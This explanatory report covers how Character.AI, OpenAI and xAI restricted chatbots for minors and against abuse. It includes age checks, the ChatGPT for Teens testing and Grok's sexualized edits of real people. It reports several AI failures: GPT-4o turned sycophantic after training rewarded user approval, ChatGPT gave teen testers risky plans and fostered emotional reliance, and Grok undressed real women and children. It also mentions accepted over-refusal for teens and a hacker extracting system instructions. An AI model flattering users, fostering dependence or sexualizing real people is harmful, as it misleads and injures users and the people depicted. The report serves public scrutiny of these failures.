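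Some critics worried about the ban itself. Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, said that Character.AI had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. She added that the features that encouraged dependence would remain for adults. The month of falling time limits partly addressed the first concern. There is little public evidence about how many of these teenagers were distressed afterward, were relieved, or found another companion app.

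Many teenagers probably moved to other chatbots after the ban, given Anand's account of the milder controls. Teenagers who want a romantic chatbot can find one elsewhere, so the ban could reduce harm on Character.AI more than it reduces harm overall. The company could do little about that by itself.

### How well the age checks hold

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a proper test of the age checks, such as a measurement of how many teenagers the age model misses. The available evidence consists of complaints. Coleman alleged in January 2026 that the restriction applied only to people who reported being under 18, and that children could still reach open-ended chat with a false birthdate or other known workarounds. This seems to conflict with the company's description of a model that estimates age from behavior, but both could be true if the model existed and caught few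 of the children who lied.

Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, gives similar advice in an undated guide. It lists a minimum age of 16, says there is no age verification, and warns that users can easily enter a fake age. It also says the company was still working on the ban, so the guide may predate the new checks, or the ban may have started later in Britain. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reported that the ban would start in the United States.

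According to company records that Kentucky cited, people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts on Character.AI by March 13, 2025, and more than 2.1 million of those had a declared age under 18. That is just under 10%, close to the share Anand gave for the whole service. Both figures rely on ages that users entered themselves, so the true share of minors was probably larger.

### Whether the ban helped cause the bankruptcy

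Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company's finances mostly suggest causes other than the ban.

The most detailed figures come from a court declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive at the time of the filing. The news site 404 Media reported them, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes that report. The monthly averages for 2026 below are eight-month totals divided by eight.

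| Item | Period | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing | 2025 | 10 |
| Computing | January–August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits | January–August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue | Highest month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources | Highest month | 5.3 |
| Overall loss | As of August 2026 | 8–9 |

In 2024 the company spent at least $8.5 million more each month on computing than it has ever earned in a month. Garcia did not sue until October of that year, and the ban came the following year. Even in 2026, after large cuts, the company spent more each month on computing alone than it earned in its best month.

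The ban could have cost Character.AI only a limited amount of revenue. If minors had brought in a fifth of all revenue, twice their declared share of users, losing all of them would have cost at most about $1.1 million a month, when the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The ban would also have saved money, because the average user cost more in computing than they brought in. If much of the computing bill was for training or fixed contracts, the saving would have been smaller than that average suggests, but it would still have offset some of the lost revenue.

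Indirect effects are harder to measure. A service that loses its youngest users also loses some of its future adult users, which may have led investors to value it less. Coinlive reported that Anand expected that "some users will churn". Adams said that many employees left because they doubted the company's long-term viability, though the losses alone gave them good reason to.

The company blamed its trouble partly on legal and regulatory pressure. In a court filing, it cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without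 its legal problems. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reported that the company, with more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs.

Legal costs should be attributed to the alleged harm, not to the ban. Character.AI would have faced the families' suits, and probably more, if it had kept teenagers on the service. The ban did not end the legal pressure, as Kentucky sued six weeks after it took effect. The ban therefore seems to have been at most a minor cause of a failure that was already likely.

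### The states' objections and the sale

The bankruptcy left it unclear whether the ban would outlast the company that had imposed it. On October 14, 2026, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court setting out what they thought any sale would have to address. The notice is a warning that the states might object, not yet a lawsuit or a formal objection. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) confirms the number of attorneys general, and *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the notice at length.

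The attorneys general objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not apply to Stories. They added that it is "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They had tried and failed to agree on terms with Character.AI before the bankruptcy.

Their last criticism also applies to most of the restrictions in earlier cases. Google, for example, could restore the gorilla label at any time. The risk of reversal is greater here because the buyer of a company that loses millions of dollars a month has to find more revenue, and could try to do so by readmitting teenagers to the main product.

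Safety training is not permanent either. According to Adams, Character.AI had cut its costs by retraining open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to download, instead of building its own. The safety training in the 2024 teen model was part of that model's weights, so the company would have had to repeat the work on any replacement. An age limit on accounts carries over to a new model, but a new owner can cancel it by changing the policy.

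The states asked that any buyer use age assurance that does not rely only on stated birthdates, limit minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and maintain safeguards for users in crisis. They also wanted limits on training models with old chats. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of the states' nine conditions. Later in November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

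On December 2, 2026, Character.AI named the winners of its bankruptcy auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, would take over the app, the models and the brand for more than $32 million. That sum includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, would pay $20 million for certain assets, including a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

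Character.AI said that no accounts of users under 18, and none of their data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. Like the ban, this promise depends on the company correctly identifying minors. The attorneys general had already argued that the company had probably classed a significant amount of minors' data as adult data after years without adequate age checks. If so, those minors' chats will pass to the buyer along with the adults' accounts.

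The company also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety standards, but it did not mention the ban on open-ended chat. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the states can ask the court then to make the age limit a condition of the sale. If the court approves, the company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

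## ChatGPT: retraining for distress and a separate service for teenagers

Families have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over teenagers' suicides. Character.AI eventually barred teenagers from open-ended chat, but OpenAI still allows them on ChatGPT and has tried to change how it answers them. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, then added a growing set of rules for minors. It has published unusually detailed figures on the retraining, and a nonprofit has tested ChatGPT's answers to teenagers before and after the rules changed.

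### The update that flattered users

A few months before that work began, OpenAI had made ChatGPT worse by retraining it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT was then using, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

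OpenAI traced the fault to reinforcement learning, in which it scores responses using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. If a frank reply and a flattering one score about equally on everything else, even a small bonus for popularity can make training favor the flattering one.

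The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The system instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted these instructions before and after OpenAI removed the update, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

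OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Users' approval was a poor check for sycophancy because the training had already rewarded answers that users liked.

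By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system instructions late that night, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, and users kept all of ChatGPT's features.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block a launch over bad behavior even when its metrics were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early, and to refine its training methods and system instructions to steer the model away from flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had described the behavior it wanted but had not checked whether the update produced it.

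### The Raine lawsuit and the retraining for distress

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI has denied the allegations, as *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reported.

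That month, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Microsoft had addressed a similar weakness in Bing by limiting each session to five turns. A cap would suit ChatGPT less well, because many people use it for long pieces of work and cutting off someone who is talking about suicide could be dangerous. OpenAI mainly tried to improve ChatGPT's answers instead.

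OpenAI first changed which model answered some sensitive conversations. In early September, it said it had begun sending them to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The company said these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This routing needs no retraining, but it helps only if the software detects the distress.

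OpenAI then retrained GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model, and reported the results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, the company wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses and had outside experts review it. It used the guides to train and score the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's answers.

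### How OpenAI measured the improvement

To measure the change, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's answers to real users fell short of the guides, asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, and ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in bad answers to real users | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
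|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three methods showed a large improvement. In the automated tests, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9% (a score of 91%), a cut of about three-fifths. OpenAI picked the hardest cases for these tests, conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong. The estimate for real conversations about suicide reflects both the retraining and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

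The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence, because the other two measures define success by OpenAI's own guides. The ratings also show the smallest gains, though the comparison was with a different model. Clinicians who rated the same answer agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated score of 97% therefore means the model closely followed OpenAI's guide, but some clinicians would still object to some of those answers.

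OpenAI built a new test from realistic long conversations that were likely to go wrong and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. This addressed the weakness it had admitted in August. It later tested "safety summaries" as a way to recognize danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI said users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that the added caution did not spoil ordinary use.

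Even a low failure rate affects many people at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such estimates are uncertain, because when a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

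The retraining clearly changed what ChatGPT wrote, but none of these figures measure what happened to the users. An answer can follow the guide and still fail to help, and OpenAI has not published evidence on whether fewer people came to harm.

### What OpenAI restricted for teenagers

OpenAI also began treating minors differently. A watchdog group had found in 2025 that ChatGPT would tell researchers posing as 13-year-olds how to get drunk and how to hide an eating disorder, and would write them a suicide letter to their parents. According to Ortutay (2026) in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenagers about a risky activity, then gave them detailed, personalized plans for it.

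In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT during set hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert when the system detects a possible crisis, but they can't read the conversations. The controls don't help families that never link accounts, and experience with social media suggests that most families get little from such tools, according to *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute.

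On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages on its consumer plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, including the user's stated age, the account's age, and when and how the person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI said the system defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access through Persona, as on Character.AI. OpenAI concedes in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that the predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rates.

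ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for certain accounts, so it isn't a separate app or model. It combines existing protections with new ones, including study tools and a stricter section of the Model Spec for users under 18.

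Some of these rules restrict how teenagers can use OpenAI's products, while others only change the answers they get. Quiet Hours, for example, blocks all access to ChatGPT for a period that a parent or teenager chooses. OpenAI also stopped adults from starting private messages with teenagers in Sora, its video product, according to the company's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

Most of the rules in ChatGPT for Teens change how ChatGPT answers. Teenagers can still ask about anything, but ChatGPT should refuse romantic role-play, avoid suggesting that it has feelings for the user, and give less graphic answers about violence. These rules let teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork and advice, but they work only if the model follows them or a filter catches answers that break them. OpenAI has not explained which rules rely on retraining and which on system instructions or filters.

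OpenAI added more measures of both kinds in the fall. By then it also faced lawsuits over violence, including one that seven families filed in April 2026 after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families alleged that the shooter had talked extensively with ChatGPT about gun violence, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

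On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions looked harmless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). For users of all ages, ChatGPT would also stop reconstructing past mass attacks or explaining how the attackers got their weapons. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT could end a chat if someone seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*). Unlike the limits on answers, these measures cut off a user's access, and they depend on behavior instead of age.

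OpenAI expected to start introducing the changes within a few weeks. It was already more cautious when recent chats showed warning signs, and was still "working to apply" the stricter limits to everyone it predicted was under 18, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A 16-year-old who asks a harmless question about a hunting rifle will presumably get a vaguer answer than before. OpenAI seems to have accepted such over-refusal for teenagers because it can't reliably tell from a single question who is dangerous.

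### An outside test of the new service

When ChatGPT for Teens launched, child safety experts told Engadget that it needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute published such a test on October 7, 2026. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer something safe.

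The institute had run a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August. It repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The figures below compare ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

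| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The 74% figure means that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. That is a poor result, but the earlier version had missed almost as many. The clearest decline was in how often ChatGPT named a hotline, though the change varied widely by topic. The share of answers naming one fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed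 one, according to the psychiatrists.

ChatGPT did much better at withholding harmful help. It generally didn't give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. The institute's clinical reviewers often thought the advice itself was good. The overall rating was severe because the institute requires a 95% success rate at recognizing crises, and ChatGPT fell below that rate for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania.

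Testers found little change in how ChatGPT talked about itself. It told them its favorite color was "probably deep blue". When one tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same answer it had given before the launch. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

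This appears to conflict with OpenAI's score of 97% on emotional reliance because the two organizations were measuring different things. OpenAI's October 2025 post gives an example of a good answer to a user who prefers the chatbot to people. The answer includes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" and "I can be here anytime", along with a statement that the user deserves connection with others. The institute criticized language like this for implying that the chatbot has feelings and is always available. OpenAI therefore trained the model toward a warm tone that the institute considers a risk to teenagers, and more of the same training would not settle the disagreement. OpenAI's new rules for minors are closer to the institute's view, but the model often didn't follow them.

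Teenagers could also bypass two of the parental controls. Study Hours starts new chats in a tutoring mode, but a teenager could leave that mode by deleting a short tag from the message box. ChatGPT then completed every assignment that testers gave it. A teenager could not bypass Quiet Hours from inside the app, but could do so by changing the device's time zone.

To test the parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour. No parent account got an alert. The system sent a total of four alerts for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

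### OpenAI's reply and the limits of the test

OpenAI rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that alerts need about three hours to start working after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, but it added this to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not say how many. Without that number, the new accounts are weak evidence about how alerts work once linking is complete. They do show that a parent could link an account, see confirmation that it had worked, and still not have working alerts for hours.

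On hotlines, OpenAI said its much larger dataset showed an increase in the crisis resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both results could be correct. If ChatGPT began naming hotlines in more conversations about drugs and ADHD but in fewer about depression, the total could rise while teenagers with depression got less help. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its figures by topic. OpenAI also said it had deliberately let teenagers leave Study Hours, after consulting experts and teenagers.

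The institute acknowledged a more basic limitation, which is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. That change, rather than ChatGPT for Teens, could have caused the fall in hotline referrals. This weakens the claim that the new service made things worse, but the fall was equally bad for a teenager who needed a hotline in September, whatever caused it.

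Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, and the institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Common Sense Media. The institute says it has full control over its findings, and OpenAI's funding evidently did not lead to a lenient rating.

### What happens when the age estimate is wrong

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would detect a child using an adult account. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle school homework and puberty. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teenage service.

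OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals rather than relying on one statement, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Since the institute stopped after seven days, its test doesn't prove that the system would never have identified these users. Two weeks is still a long time for a child in crisis, though OpenAI said that users get some added protection while they wait, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has since strengthened the system to keep checking for new signals, but there seems to be no published retest.

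OpenAI hasn't published error rates, so this example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and an age classifier correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of adults. Of 1,000 users, 100 are minors and 900 are adults. The classifier flags 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the people it flags are adults. It also misses 10 minors.

In this invented example, the classifier correctly identifies 90% of adults and 90% of minors, but half the users it flags as minors are adults, because adults far outnumber minors. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. At that scale, the same rates would put 90 million adults in the teenage service and leave 10 million minors outside it.

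A developer can set the classifier to flag fewer people. If it flagged 2% of adults and 70% of minors, it would flag 18 adults and 70 minors out of the same 1,000 users. Adults would make up about a fifth of those flagged, but the number of missed minors would triple to 30.

A developer can tolerate more wrongly flagged adults when being flagged restricts them less. Under a ban, each of the 90 adults loses the product until they hand over a selfie or an identity document, and some will leave instead. If the product only changes its answers, they can carry on with most of what they were doing and may never notice. OpenAI can therefore flag people on weaker evidence than Character.AI can, which should let it protect more of the minors who lie about their age.

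The 10 missed minors get the adult version under either approach, so their only protection is how the model treats all users. This is a strong reason for OpenAI to keep retraining the adult version. The 2025 work on distress applied to all users, so it also reached children whom no age check would have caught.

The institute proposed treating all users as minors until they prove they are adults, and keeping minors out until OpenAI fixes the faults. In the example, this would keep out all the minors except the few who cheat the identity check, but all 900 adults would have to prove their age. A year earlier, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) had also argued for exclusion, saying that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors "until it is proven safe for them".

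OpenAI answers that teenagers need access to AI. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The company has an obvious interest in keeping them as users, and the figure doesn't show how many also confide in it. A ban could also push teenagers to other chatbots. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that they may drift toward ones with fewer safeguards, and pointed to the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play.

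A complete ban is harder to justify for ChatGPT than for Character.AI, where open-ended chat with a companion was the main product. A narrower restriction might be more reasonable, such as limiting teenagers' time in personal conversation while leaving homework help open. But OpenAI would have to tell the two apart, and a teenager who starts by asking about an essay may go on to mention self-harm. Closing the chat at that point could prevent a referral the teenager needs.

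## Grok: limits on editing images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly harmed people who were not using it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Age checks and parental controls protect a product's own users, so they would have done little for the people in the pictures. xAI first limited part of the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked one category of edits for everyone. Journalists found gaps in both measures.

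### How Grok came to edit strangers' photos

People could use Grok in three places, and xAI's restrictions did not treat them alike. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law, distinguishes them:

- The @Grok account takes part in conversations on X much like any other account. When a user asks it for an image in a public thread, everyone can see the reply.
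- Grok on X is a chatbot built into the network. Other people see what it makes only if the user shares a link.
- Standalone Grok is xAI's own website and app, where images are also private unless the user shares them.

xAI built up the editing feature over more than a year. Grok could generate images from August 2024, and the @Grok account gained that ability in March 2025 and began editing photos about a month later. In July 2025 xAI put a new model, Grok Imagine, into all three places. It was better at preserving the face in the original photo, which also made a fake more convincing. On December 23 and 24, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. It took the user to Standalone Grok.

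People had been using Grok to undress women in photos since at least May 2025, but the requests multiplied after the button appeared. The companies told the Commissioner that they began investigating on December 28. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls who looked 12 to 16 years old. xAI announced its first restriction 12 days later.

### How many images there were

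Researchers and journalists estimated the number of edits while they were still spreading or soon afterward. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each analyzed a sample of Grok's images. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted what the @Grok account posted in 24 hours. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated the number from X's data.

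| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | Over 20,000 | More than half showed people in minimal attire; 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | 24 hours, probably January 5–6 | Posts by the @Grok account | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour, 85% of its output |
| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | 4.4 million posts | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, 41% of the total |
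| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualized images, 65% of the total |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only images of women and chose a conservative figure, while the CCDH also counted images of men and children. The CCDH used AI to help sort its sample and found 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied the sample's share of sexualized images to all 4.6 million images.

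The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualized children. Many later accounts repeat this figure, but it is less certain than the total. It represents 0.5% of all the images, or about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. A person or software also had to judge age from appearance. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore have been harmless.

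Even the lower estimates are very high. Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour during her count, so Grok was producing about 85 times as many. Those sites already offered the same service to anyone who looked for it, but Grok put it inside a popular social network, where the @Grok account published each result immediately. Displacement is therefore probably less of a worry than it was with Character.AI's teenagers. A user whom X shuts out can go to another site, but that site won't post the picture in a thread where the victim's acquaintances may see it.

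The counts from X also leave out images people made in private. xAI told the Commissioner that it could not reliably estimate how many harmful deepfakes came from Standalone Grok. Wired reported in early January that images from the website and app were far more graphic than those on X, so the counts may leave out the worst images.

### The limit to paying subscribers

On January 9, 2026, the @Grok account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". But TechSpot reported that the change only stopped free users from getting images through the account's public replies, and that they could still edit pictures on X's website and in its mobile apps. The standalone Grok app had not changed.

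The argument for limiting access to subscribers was that X can identify them more easily because it has their payment details. Musk had said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. If users believed him, having a card on file might deter them. The limit also reduced the number of people who could misuse the account, since most X users don't pay.

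Nolan (2026) collected objections to the limit in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service" and called the move insulting to victims. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, said that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, had found users making explicit fakes from her photos. She called the limit "a money grab" and said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

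St. Clair's experience is the best evidence against the deterrence argument, because verified accounts on X generally belong to paying subscribers, who had already given X the details that were supposed to deter them. Deterrence also depends on enforcement, and some victims told reporters that X had not answered their complaints.

The limit may still have reduced the number of images. When AI Forensics took another sample on January 13 and 14, close to 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half around the new year. Most of that drop came before X announced its next restriction. But X may have started blocking edits before the announcement, since the European Commission had already noted "additional measures" by then. The share also doesn't show how many images were made. And even if the number fell sharply, X could still be accused of selling access to the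 tool, because subscribers could use it to make such pictures.

### The block on revealing clothing

X announced further limits on January 14, hours after Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quoted the company's statement, which set limits based on payment, content and location.

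| What X restricted | For whom | Where in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or editing any image | Users who don't pay | The @Grok account |
| Editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis | Everyone, including subscribers | The @Grok account |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Everyone in countries where such images are illegal | The @Grok account and Grok on X |

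None of these limits mentioned Standalone Grok. This was a serious omission because the "Edit Image" button on X led there, so a rule for the @Grok account might not affect people who used the button.

X said it applied the geographical block in Britain, among other countries. But according to TechSpot, The Verge found that people there could still use free accounts on X's apps and websites to make sexualized edits of real women. Grok also still generated images of men in bikinis, which suggests that X designed the block mainly for images of women. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the standalone app reportedly continued to undress real people.

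Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts after the new limits took effect. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026) found that the chatbot sometimes made sexualized images even when the reporters said the subjects did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* added that Grok edited some photos after the reporters had described the people in them as abuse victims. But the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, said the @Grok account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualized pictures.

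The restrictions therefore seem to have worked best in public replies, where the abuse was most visible and researchers could count it. This helped the people in the photos, since publication did much of the damage, but it protected them less from someone who made an image privately and posted it elsewhere.

By March 19, xAI had also limited Grok Imagine on its own website and app to paying subscribers, more than two months after it first announced a subscriber limit. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. According to Digital Policy Alert, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, planned to run tests in February and March using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's October update on the case includes no results from those tests.

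### Whether xAI changed the model

X's January 14 statement mentioned "technological measures" and geographical blocking, but not retraining. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described the company as disabling that ability. This wording could describe almost any change, so how the limits worked is more informative.

The January changes were probably capability restrictions, such as filters and product settings, rather than retraining. Grok Imagine was the image model in all three places, so if xAI had retrained it to decline these edits, it should have declined them everywhere. Instead, the public account largely stopped making them while other routes stayed open. A rule that applies only in certain countries also suggests a check outside the model, because the weights are the same wherever the user is. However, xAI could have run different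 versions of the model in different places, or retrained it later. By June the Privacy Commissioner was describing "a layered set of safeguards", which could include retraining.

Ajder had complained that the subscriber limit did not involve "any alignment or meaningful limitations to the model itself". A filter can block an edit just as well as a retrained model can refuse it, so for the people in the photos, xAI's choice of method mattered less than whether the protection covered every way users could reach the model. But a developer has to install a filter at each access point, and xAI evidently missed some. A change to the model's weights would have applied wherever those weights were used.

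### A model that did what users asked

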